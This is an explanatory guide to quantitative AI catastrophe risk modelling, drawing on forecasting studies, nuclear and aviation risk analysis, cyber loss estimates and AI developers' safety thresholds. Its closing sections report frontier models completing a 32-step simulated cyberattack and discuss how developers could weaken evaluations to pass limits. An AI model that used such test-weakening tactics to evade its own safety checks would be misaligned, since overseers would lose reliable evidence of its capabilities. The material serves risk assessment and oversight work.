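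*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment with AI forecasters. For each of 500 questions about current events, a model forecast three to five related sub-questions. When the final forecaster was given those forecasts, its Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132. (The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened, so lower is better.) The final forecaster read the sub-forecasts and made its own estimate rather than multiplying them, and it also had extra research, some of it two days newer. The experiment therefore supports using the parts as evidence for an overall judgement, but not calculating the answer directly from them.

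### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky argues in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* that multiplying the probabilities of successive stages tends to make events look too unlikely. His main example is from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each a 50% chance, which makes the overall chance about 2%. After Trump had passed four, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put it at 74%, equivalent to about 86% for each stage.

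Yudkowsky blames three habits: people update too little on the success of earlier stages, forget alternative routes, and prefer middling probabilities. Someone who wants a low answer can therefore get one by listing more stages.

Yudkowsky's other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that every probability in the estimate already assumed success at the earlier stages. He conceded that this is hard to do well, because few people can imagine being surprised five times in a row and reason as they would afterwards. But businesses routinely estimate what share of visitors will become customers by multiplying the rates for each step, and he says this works much better than guessing the total.

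Kaufman has the better argument about the method, since the multiplication is correct if the conditional probabilities are. Silver's miss is also weak evidence against the method, because events with a 2% chance happen one time in fifty. But the habits that Yudkowsky describes matter most when there is no data to correct them, and an analyst of AI catastrophes usually can't measure each step the way a business can with thousands of customers.

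The forum post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the opposite mistake, in which a long list of alternative routes makes an event look too likely. Twenty independent routes at 5% each give a 64% chance that at least one succeeds. If the true figure for each is 0.5%, the total is under 10%, and few people could distinguish 0.5% from 5% by intuition.

### Ask for the parts or for the total?

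In 2026 the AI safety researcher Fabien Roger and the SaferAI team publicly debated whether SaferAI's cyber models needed to break risk into separate factors. Roger suggested giving cybersecurity experts a full description of a new AI model and asking them how much damage it would do in a year. Experts who answer that question can account for feedback effects that SaferAI's product of attempts, success rates and losses leaves out. Attacks increase if they become very profitable, companies spend more on defence when they lose more, the easiest targets run out, and governments may step in if the damage gets large enough.

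Leaving out how attackers and victims respond can cause a large error. Suppose AI doubles the success rate of an attack, so the estimated losses double. If the higher profits also draw in 50% more attempts, losses triple. If victims instead respond by cutting the success rate to 1.2 times its original level, losses rise by only 20%.

SaferAI replied that experts in its workshops found narrow questions easier to reason about and agreed on them more readily. Roger thought this was a bad reason to prefer narrow questions. If experts agree on every part but disagree on the total, they must disagree about how the parts fit together, and the organisers' choice of model then hides that disagreement.

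SaferAI's better argument for estimating each step separately was that experts who give different totals may be picturing different attacks. Narrow questions get everyone to consider the same attack, so any remaining differences are real disagreements about a particular step. A total also doesn't show a defender which step to block. But the team conceded that its models' biggest drawback was probably that they treat attackers and defenders as static, and that it had not tested step-by-step estimates against direct estimates of the total. It hoped to use the direct estimates to correct the step-by-step ones.

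Roger is right that the product leaves out important effects, but experts who answer directly may leave them out too. They may just take last year's losses and add something for AI.

### An experiment that would decide it

Researchers could recruit about 90 cybersecurity experts, give them all the same briefing on a new AI model and the same number of hours, and assign them at random to three groups:

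- One group estimates the totals directly and writes down its reasons.
- One group estimates the parts, and the researchers multiply them.
- One group estimates the parts, sees the product, and then gives a total of its own.

All three groups would forecast figures that somebody will publish within a year, such as how many victims ransomware gangs name on their websites, by country and company size. The researchers would then compare the groups' error ratios and check how often the experts' ranges contained the true figure.

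If Roger is right, the direct group will be more accurate and its written reasons will mention feedback. If SaferAI is right, the direct group's reasons will describe different attacks, and the researchers will be able to trace disagreements in the second group to particular steps. Both could be partly right, in which case the third group should do best.

The test would have to be large. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* suggests that four forecasters could make 70 forecasts in under six hours. But Bosse and colleagues used 500 questions, and their improvement still disappeared in about one in 18 of the random resamples they drew to check it. The researchers would also need several years of results, because one surprise, such as a police operation that shuts down a major gang, can affect many forecasts for the same year. SaferAI spent $10,000 and eight weeks on one scenario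 with nine experts, whom its paper on the cyber models calls a convenience sample. Even a clear result would apply only to common crimes, and analysts would have to assume it also held for catastrophes.

### The first reactor study

SaferAI takes nuclear power as its model. In October 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), which used fault trees and event trees to estimate the risk from American reactors. Its figures implied about one core accident every 200 years in a fleet of 100 reactors. In its press release, the NRC put the yearly chance that a reactor accident would kill someone living near a plant at one in five billion.

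After complaints from Congress, the NRC asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1978), Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues praised the method but could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low. They were certain that the ranges around those probabilities were too narrow, because of sparse data, poor statistics and a weak treatment of failures that share a common cause. They also found that the study's staff had evaded some sound criticisms, and that the executive summary, the only part most people read, played down the uncertainty and the possible harm.

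On 18 January 1979, the NRC (1979) withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer regarded the estimate of overall risk as reliable. It still supported wider use of this kind of analysis, and staff could use the study's figures to compare designs if they took the criticisms into account.

Ten weeks later, part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, and the operators, misreading what was happening, cut back the emergency cooling. WASH-1400 had listed small leaks, minor disturbances and human error as important sources of risk, when regulators were more concerned with large pipe breaks. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's priorities did not reflect this finding.

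This was a modest success for quantification, and its supporters often cite it. The study's ranking of dangers was useful even though its total was unreliable. But "human error" is a broad category that would fit many accidents, and one accident can't show that the whole ranking was right.

Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, the industry's reply to the Lewis report, argued that the study's average was most likely 12 times too high and its error bars 13 times too small. The two sides disagreed about the direction of the error, but both thought the study had claimed far too much precision.

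### Predicted and observed accidents

Reactors have now run long enough that we can compare the models with experience. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) gives the NRC's side. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) uses the worldwide record to the end of 2012 to argue against the models.

| Source | Core-damage accidents per reactor-year |
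|---|---|
| WASH-1400 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Average of recent studies of American plants | 1 in 20,000 |
| American record (one accident) | 1 in 3,840 |
| World record (eight accidents) | 1 in 1,906 |
| Makers' claims for three newer designs | 1 in 1.4 million to 1 in 10 million |

(Siu and colleagues call the match between the first two rows largely a coincidence, because WASH-1400 gave no figures for earthquakes or fires.)

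The American record looks five times worse than the prediction, but it contains only one accident. If the true rate were the predicted 1 in 20,000, the chance of at least one accident in 3,840 reactor-years would be about 17%, so Three Mile Island doesn't refute the models. Siu and colleagues put the 90% range for the American rate at 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,250, which includes the prediction.

The worldwide accident record is much harder to reconcile with that rate. At 1 in 20,000, analysts would expect 0.76 accidents in 15,247 reactor-years. Eight occurred, and the chance of eight or more is about one in 700,000. One tsunami caused three of the eight, the meltdowns at Fukushima. Rose and Sweeting, in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, discuss whether accidents at the same site count as independent. Treating Fukushima as one accident leaves six, and the chance of six or more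 is still only about one in 7,000.

The NRC answers that this comparison treats all reactors as alike. The studies behind the 1 in 20,000 cover American plants, whose own estimates range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 250,000, not the Soviet design at Chernobyl. Plants have also improved after each accident. This is a fair objection to using the world average for a particular American plant, but a less convincing defence of the makers' claims. Raju allowed for safety standards that improve exponentially over time and still could not reconcile figures that low with the record. The new designs may well be safer, but no operating record comes close to showing that a reactor melts down only once in ten million years.

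The models' inputs have held up better than their totals. According to Siu and colleagues, the failure rates used for pumps, valves and other components generally agree with operating records. Early experts even overestimated how often the events that start accidents would occur. So a model can have sound inputs and still omit a tsunami that floods the backup generators. Similarly, a laboratory trial that confirms one step of an AI threat model doesn't show whether the model leaves out other ways a catastrophe could happen.

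### Cyber risk has little to show

Cyberattacks are common, but when Verendel (2009) surveyed 90 papers on measuring security in *Quantified Security is a Weak Hypothesis*, he found that researchers had seldom tested their methods against data from real systems. Woods and Böhme (2021) reviewed later statistical work in *SoK: Quantifying Cyber Risk* and showed why such tests are difficult. Companies that attract more attackers also tend to buy more protection, so a study that doesn't measure the threat can find that better-protected companies suffer more breaches.

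Practitioners have doubts about FAIR in particular. In Risk.net's *Modelling cyber risk*, the chief information security officer of JP Morgan calls estimates of the loss from a given cyber event "at best, a guess". Other critics say FAIR's results are only as good as its inputs, while supporters value it for prioritising threats. One risk manager adds that a bank with weak defences may escape attack as long as criminals think it is strong. In FAIR's terms, threat event frequency then depends on the bank's reputation as well as its defences.

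A company could test its own FAIR estimates fairly easily. If it gives 90% ranges for the yearly losses from 30 separate threats, about 27 of the actual losses should fall inside their ranges. If only 18 do, the ranges are too narrow. The company has to record the estimates in advance and keep the ones that turn out to be wrong.

Society as a whole can't yet run that test on AI's contribution to cybercrime. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* examined 27 estimates, which ranged from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars. It then combined a British survey of businesses, an American survey of individuals and figures for security spending into a new estimate of about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. A 20% increase would add $100 billion, enough to cross the damage thresholds that some AI companies use. But the range is nine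 times as wide as that increase, and GovAI concludes that the data are too incomplete for anyone to detect such a rise directly.

Changes are sometimes easier to measure than levels. If losses rise 20%, a survey that misses half of them every year will still show a 20% rise. But victims become more or less willing to report crimes over time, the definitions of those crimes change, and even a clear rise might have causes other than AI. GovAI suggests looking for more specific evidence, such as AI-generated code in malware and discussion of AI tools on criminal forums. That evidence would help to test whether a model is right about how AI adds to the damage, which may be the most that anyone can check for now.

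### When the model itself is wrong

Ranges like the ones in Step 6 cover uncertainty about the inputs. They don't cover the chance that the model has the wrong structure, or that somebody made a mistake in the arithmetic. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed that for very small risks this chance can matter more than everything in the model. If *e* is the chance that the model is wrong,

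total risk = (1 − e) × risk if the model is right + e × risk if it is wrong

Suppose a model gives a risk of one in a million. There is a 1% chance that the model is wrong, and in that case the true risk is one in a thousand:

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.000011

The total is eleven times the model's answer, and over 90% of it comes from the possibility of error.

Raju describes a real example. In 1966 General Electric put the chance of a catastrophic reactor failure at one in a million per year, because three major systems would all have to fail and each failed once in a hundred years. Multiplying those probabilities is valid only if nothing can disable all three systems at once. Anyone who thought there was even a 1% chance that this assumption was false should not have reported one in a million.

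The correction matters much less for large risks. If Carlsmith's argument for a 5% risk has a 20% chance of being wrong, and the risk would then be 0.1%, the combined estimate is still about 4%. Reviewers should therefore be most suspicious of the smallest numbers, including any claim that several layers of AI safeguards make a catastrophe nearly impossible.

Model error can also make comparisons unreliable, even though people often consider them the safe use of a doubtful model. In the one-in-a-million example, a safeguard that halves the modeled risk lowers the total risk by less than 5%. Having a second team build its own model independently might help more, because that team could find the error.

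The formula's weakness is that both *e* and the risk if the model is wrong are guesses. An analyst should try several values. If reasonable choices change the total a hundredfold, the model can't support a number that small.

### The case against existential risk probabilities

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that governments should not act on estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. It considers three ways to support such an estimate. Insurers can predict car accidents from past ones, but there is no set of similar events from which to predict extinction by AI. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from physical laws, but no comparable theory exists for AI. The remaining way is personal judgement, and the paper argues that expressing a judgement as a number makes it look more rigorous than it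 is.

A good forecasting record doesn't solve the problem, because errors about rare events barely affect the usual scores. Suppose a forecaster always says 1% when the true chance is 0.01%. This hundredfold exaggeration worsens the forecaster's Brier score by less than 0.0001 on average, about a ninetieth of the improvement that Bosse and colleagues measured. Showing that 1% was too high would take about 300 such questions, all without an event. Forecasts of human extinction can't be tested this way, because there is only one such question and no one would survive to score it if extinction happened.

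Narayanan and Kapoor also argue on political grounds that a government should give people reasons they can examine when it restricts what they may do, and that one expert's intuition is not such a reason. They prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of views about the risk.

Officials who decide whether to adopt a safeguard are making a judgement about the chance of catastrophe, even if they don't write it down. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and would halve the chance of a catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion. It pays for itself if that chance is above 0.02%, so an official who rejects it on grounds of cost is acting as if the chance were lower. Writing down the estimate at least lets other people object to it.

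This reply shows that officials need some view of the risk, but it doesn't make anyone's view accurate. In the survey on human-caused outbreaks, the middle half of the forecasts spanned a factor of 200, and a range that wide can justify almost any policy. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore persuasive against relying on a single, unsupported probability of extinction. It has less force against a model like Righetti's, in which a trial can show that one of the terms is wrong, and little against the calculation with the safeguard, which needs only a judgement about whether the risk is above or below 0.02%.

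### A reviewer's checklist

1. **Has the model predicted anything that people have since observed?** If not, ask which published figure could prove it wrong within a year or two.
2. **Are the parts easier to judge than the total?** If experts disagree as much about the parts, splitting has probably not helped.
3. **Did anyone also ask for the total directly?** A large gap between the two answers needs an explanation, because it may come from feedback that the product leaves out.
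4. **How do attackers, defenders and governments respond in the model?** If they don't respond at all, ask which way each response would move the result.
5. **Is the result far below anything in the historical record?** Recalculate it with a 1% and a 10% chance that the model is wrong.
6. **Does the stated range cover the structure of the model as well as its inputs?** If it covers only the inputs, it is too narrow.
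7. **Could existing data reveal the change that the model predicts?** If not, the lack of a visible rise is no evidence against the model, and a visible rise is weak evidence for it.
8. **Can an outsider follow the calculation from the first input to the total?** Check whether the analysts answered their critics or only thanked them.
9. **Does the summary give the same uncertainty as the full text?** Most readers will see only the summary.

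## Step 8: Decide what the estimate can be used for

Few estimates of AI risk would pass every check in Step 7, but an estimate that fails some of them may still be good enough for a particular decision. If the total could be wrong by a factor of 100, an analyst usually can't say whether the risk is within a legal limit, but may still be able to say which of two safeguards is better.

| Decision | Form of the result | When it is good enough |
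|---|---|---|
| Does this model meet a fixed limit? | An absolute figure with its range | The whole range lies on one side of the limit |
| How much money should an insurer hold? | A range or an exceedance curve | The model includes the rare, very large losses |
| Which of many risks should people examine first? | An order-of-magnitude band | The risks differ by more than one band |
| Which safeguard should come first? | A ranking by harm prevented | The main uncertainty affects all the safeguards equally |
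| What should researchers measure next? | A list of uncertain terms | A plausible value of the term would change the decision |

### When a ranking survives

Suppose an attack causes between 10 and 1,000 expected deaths a year, and all the uncertainty is about how often people attempt it. Safeguard A would stop half of the attacks that now succeed, and safeguard B would stop a fifth. (The figures are invented.)

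| Deaths prevented a year | If the total is 10 | If the total is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard A | 5 | 500 |
| Safeguard B | 2 | 200 |

A is 2.5 times as good in both cases, because the unknown number of attempts multiplies both results. But the ranking doesn't show whether A is worth its price. If A costs $1 billion a year and officials will pay up to $10 million to prevent a death, A has to prevent at least 100 deaths a year, so the total has to be at least 200.

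The ranking can fail if the safeguards block different routes. Suppose one route is known to cause 8 deaths a year, and another could cause anywhere from 2 to 992. The total still ranges from 10 to 1,000. If A halves the first route's deaths and B halves the second's, A prevents 4 deaths a year and B prevents between 1 and 496. B is better if the second route causes more than 8 deaths a year, so researchers should try to find out next whether it does.

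In a published example, Anterola and colleagues estimated that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year to the harm from cybercrime. That figure is proportional to GovAI's estimate of worldwide cybercrime damage ($100 billion to $1 trillion), so the added harm could be from $14 billion to $136 billion. That whole range is above the $1 billion they used as a reference. Their central estimate of the added harm from access limited to vetted customers is below $1 billion, but the margin is too small for a firm conclusion.

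The range covers only the uncertainty about existing damage. The researchers guessed how much AI adds to that damage, about 14% on the central figures. But the conclusion about public access holds if AI adds at least 0.2%, or 1% if existing damage is at the bottom of its range. It also holds under more generous assumptions about defenders. Simple crimes such as phishing, which defenders can also use AI to fight, account for about 73% of the $68 billion, and removing all of that would still leave $18 billion.

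### Where the limits in other industries come from

Aviation regulators based their limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours on accident records. Serious accidents were happening about once in a million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of them. The regulators assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible failures that could be catastrophic, so the limit for each one is

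(1 in 1,000,000) × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 1 in 1,000,000,000 per flight hour

The figure of 100 was admittedly arbitrary. The limit applies to each kind of failure, so the risk for the whole aircraft may be higher.

Nobody can check this limit by flying, because that would take about three billion flight hours without a failure. Manufacturers instead calculate the failure rate from tests of the parts. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. A regulator can enforce the limit because it can reject the calculation, and an airline can't carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the regulator has certified the design. Regulators also require that no single failure be catastrophic, however unlikely it is.

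Aviation regulators don't apply their numerical limit to software, since nobody can calculate how often an undiscovered bug will cause a failure. Instead, manufacturers have to follow stricter development and testing rules for software whose failure would do more harm. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) cites these "assurance levels" as an example of turning risk analysis into concrete requirements. An AI model has more in common with software than with a hydraulic pump, which weakens aviation as a precedent for a numerical limit on AI.

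The nuclear figure has less legal force. In the United States, the NRC uses a benchmark of less than one core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years when it judges proposed changes to a plant, but meeting it isn't a condition of the licence. With 100 reactors, the benchmark would allow one such accident a century. The NRC directly enforces rules about equipment and operation instead, such as the requirement that emergency cooling keep the fuel below a set temperature after a large pipe breaks. This seems wise, because calculated accident rates have been a poor match for the worldwide record.

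### Five industries compared

Touzet and colleagues compared how five industries use risk models. They distinguish probabilistic analysis, which estimates how likely various accidents are, from deterministic analysis, which checks whether a system passes a fixed test.

| Industry | Use of probabilities | Fixed test or score |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Estimates for thousands of accident sequences | The plant must survive a list of severe accidents, even if a safety system also fails |
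| Aviation | Ratings of hazards by likelihood and severity | The aircraft must still climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off |
| Cybersecurity | FAIR estimates in dollars | Severity scores for software flaws, which mostly ignore likelihood |
| Finance | The loss that a bank should exceed on only 5% of days, for example | The bank must withstand a severe recession in a stress test |
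| US Navy submarines | Only for new technology, such as lithium-ion batteries | Inspectors must have verified evidence that the hull will stay watertight |

They draw two lessons. The first is that national regulators often make risk modelling compulsory and base the details on international standards. The second is that every industry combines the two kinds of analysis, though this lesson is weakest for cybersecurity, because a severity score doesn't guarantee anything. The submarine programme, which is the most sceptical of numbers, doesn't accept probability estimates as grounds for certification because nobody can verify them. The same objection applies to most estimates in AI.

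Touzet and colleagues outline one possible system for AI, in which developers produce the risk estimates, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare them with limits set in advance. They also argue that some harms are so severe that their probability must be zero, and that developers should have to prove this. Developers can't prove this for current AI models, because the models' behaviour comes from training and not from a design that engineers can check part by part. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into AI systems that people can verify.

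None of the five industries achieves zero risk, though. A reactor that can withstand every accident on its designers' list can still melt down in one they left out, as happened at Fukushima. Regulators could also set fixed tests for the controls around a model without understanding the model. For example, they could require a person's approval before any AI agent can order synthetic DNA, and inspectors could check whether a company complies.

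### Bands instead of exact figures

Wisakanto and colleagues think that exact probabilities for unprecedented events give a false impression of precision. They have assessors choose one of nine likelihood bands, ranging from odds of 1:1–1:10 down to less than one in a trillion, and one of six severity levels, from marginal to globally catastrophic. A table converts each pair into a risk level from 0 to 9. One simple way to estimate the likelihood is

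P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

Suppose the three probabilities for the coming year are 90%, 1% and 5%. In FAIR's terms, the second corresponds to threat event frequency and the third to susceptibility. Their product is 0.045%, or about 1 in 2,200, which belongs in a band from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. If the chance of misuse were 3% instead of 1%, the result would be about 1 in 740, one band higher. Bands make it obvious that an estimate is rough, but a moderate error can still put the estimate in the wrong band.

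The method's main advantage is breadth. Assessors look for hazards in each of an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge of dangerous subjects, its access to tools and the parts of society it could affect. They therefore rely less on past attacks than Murray and colleagues did when choosing their nine cyber scenarios. Wisakanto and colleagues say they prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one.

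The overall result is harder to use because the summary shows the highest risk level among the scenarios instead of adding them up. If thirty independent scenarios each have a probability of 1 in 2,000, the chance that at least one occurs is about 1.5%. That is two bands higher than any of them alone, but the summary would be the same as for a single scenario. When assessors still disagree after discussion, the method also takes the highest well-justified estimate, which guards against complacency but pushes the results upward. So the method suits a first search for the worst risks better than a comparison with a limit on total risk.

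### Thresholds from a Bayesian network

A proposal from the University of California, Berkeley, starts from the companies' own thresholds. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, found that companies worry about similar things, such as AI that discovers unknown software flaws or runs a whole attack by itself. They also found recurring weaknesses:

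- Companies focus on spectacular new attacks and may miss gradual improvements in ordinary ones.
- A model is either over the threshold or under it, with no probabilities in between.
- Words like "meaningful" and "significant" have no definition.
- It is often unclear what the company is comparing the model with.
- It is also unclear whether the threshold assumes a beginner or an expert attacker.

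Many companies judge a new model by how much risk it adds to that of the models already available. Unless the baseline is fixed, these increases can compound. If a company accepts any increase of up to 20%, ten models in a row could raise the risk to 1.2¹⁰ times the original level, or about six times, without any of them breaking the rule.

Jackson and colleagues propose breaking a threshold into measurable variables and connecting them in a Bayesian network, which analysts would update as evidence arrives. In their phishing example, the variables include how well the AI writes, how skilled the attacker is and how many messages the filters catch, and the outcome is whether an employee opens a malicious email.

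Some of the evidence they collected shows why the connections matter. In one experiment, 54% of recipients clicked on links in phishing emails from a fully automated AI system, about the same as for emails by human experts and well above the 12% for ordinary phishing. In the same study, an AI model detected 97.25% of phishing emails without false alarms. If a filter that good checked every message, and the emails it missed were as persuasive as the rest, 1.5% of the AI's emails would lead to a click. If the filter caught 90%, the figure would be 5.4%, even though the AI would score the same on a test of its writing.

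The phishing network is only an illustration. Jackson and colleagues concede that no standard method exists for turning test results into the network's probabilities. The outcome it models is an early step in an attack, so setting a threshold for harm would require more variables to cover what happens after the employee opens the email. Even a complete network couldn't determine how much risk is intolerable, which they regard as a question for society.

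### What the rules require in late 2026

The European Union comes closest to requiring a probability of harm. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they meet the AI Act's obligations for the most advanced models. Companies that sign must model each systemic risk and estimate the probability and severity of the harm. However, they can give these estimates in words, such as "unlikely" for probability and "high" for severity. They also set their own criteria for acceptable risk and define them mainly by what a model can do.

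The Code calls for methods that are at least "state of the art" but doesn't define the term. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* reports that there is no consensus on what it means. Researchers behind the SaferAI, Wisakanto and Berkeley methods co-wrote that paper, so even people who favour risk modelling haven't agreed on a standard that a regulator could enforce.

California's SB 53 specifies an amount of harm but no probability. It covers the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Anterola and colleagues give the same figures for New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. They took their $1 billion reference from these laws, but their estimate adds up many small crimes over a year. An estimate above $1 billion therefore doesn't mean a model has met the legal threshold. Under SB 53,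 each developer writes its own safety framework and faces penalties for breaking it, not for exceeding a limit common to all developers.

The companies' frameworks don't fill the gap. As *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* noted in April 2026, they still rely mostly on capability thresholds. Google DeepMind's threshold comes closest, since expected harm includes a probability, but it has no figure. The numbers that Jackson and colleagues found in other frameworks measure something else:

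- Magic's threshold is a tenfold cut in an expert attacker's costs.
- One of Meta's concerns software flaws that would take human experts at least a month to find.
- xAI's definition of a catastrophe is more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

These differences have practical effects. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the AI Security Institute's 32-step simulated attack in 2 of 10 attempts. OpenAI classified the model as High and added safeguards. Mythos Preview completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts, but Anthropic's policy no longer had a cyber threshold.

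### Could companies manipulate the numbers?

A company that can release a model only if the estimated risk is below a limit has a reason to want a low estimate. If it lowers each of six probabilities in a chain by a fifth, the result falls to 0.8⁶, or 26% of the original, and a reviewer might not be able to show that any of the six was wrong. It could also run weaker tests, for example by stopping them early to get a lower score. On the 32-step attack, raising the computing budget tenfold improved models' performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off.

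Even an estimate made in good faith can give false assurance. Touzet and colleagues describe this problem in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. A convincing safety case can distract people from failures that nobody examined, and a very low probability estimate could easily do the same.

But companies can also reinterpret thresholds written in words. Anthropic has a threshold for models that "significantly help" people make new kinds of biological or chemical weapons. As Anterola and colleagues recount, the company conceded in April 2026 that "many models already" gave such help if the threshold was read literally. It decided the literal reading didn't match the danger it had in mind, concluded that its new model had not reached the threshold, and said it would probably revise the wording. That may have been the right decision, but outsiders can't check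 it without knowing how much help counts as significant.

Companies can also change numerical thresholds. An early version of OpenAI's framework suggested treating a model as high-risk if it more than doubled the productivity of people carrying out cyberattacks. OpenAI later removed this figure, and Jackson and colleagues couldn't find out why. Still, anyone who compares the two versions can see exactly what changed, which is harder when a company quietly changes what it means by "significant". This is a reason to publish the number with its inputs and the reasoning behind it, but not to treat it as proof of safety.

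Fixing the test in advance would make manipulation harder. Anterola and colleagues propose that developers add safeguards as soon as a model completes the 32-step attack a single time, with the computing budget, test setup and number of attempts decided beforehand. The number of attempts matters a great deal under this rule. A model that succeeds 5% of the time would fail every attempt in 60% of tests with 10 attempts, but in only 0.6% of tests with 100.
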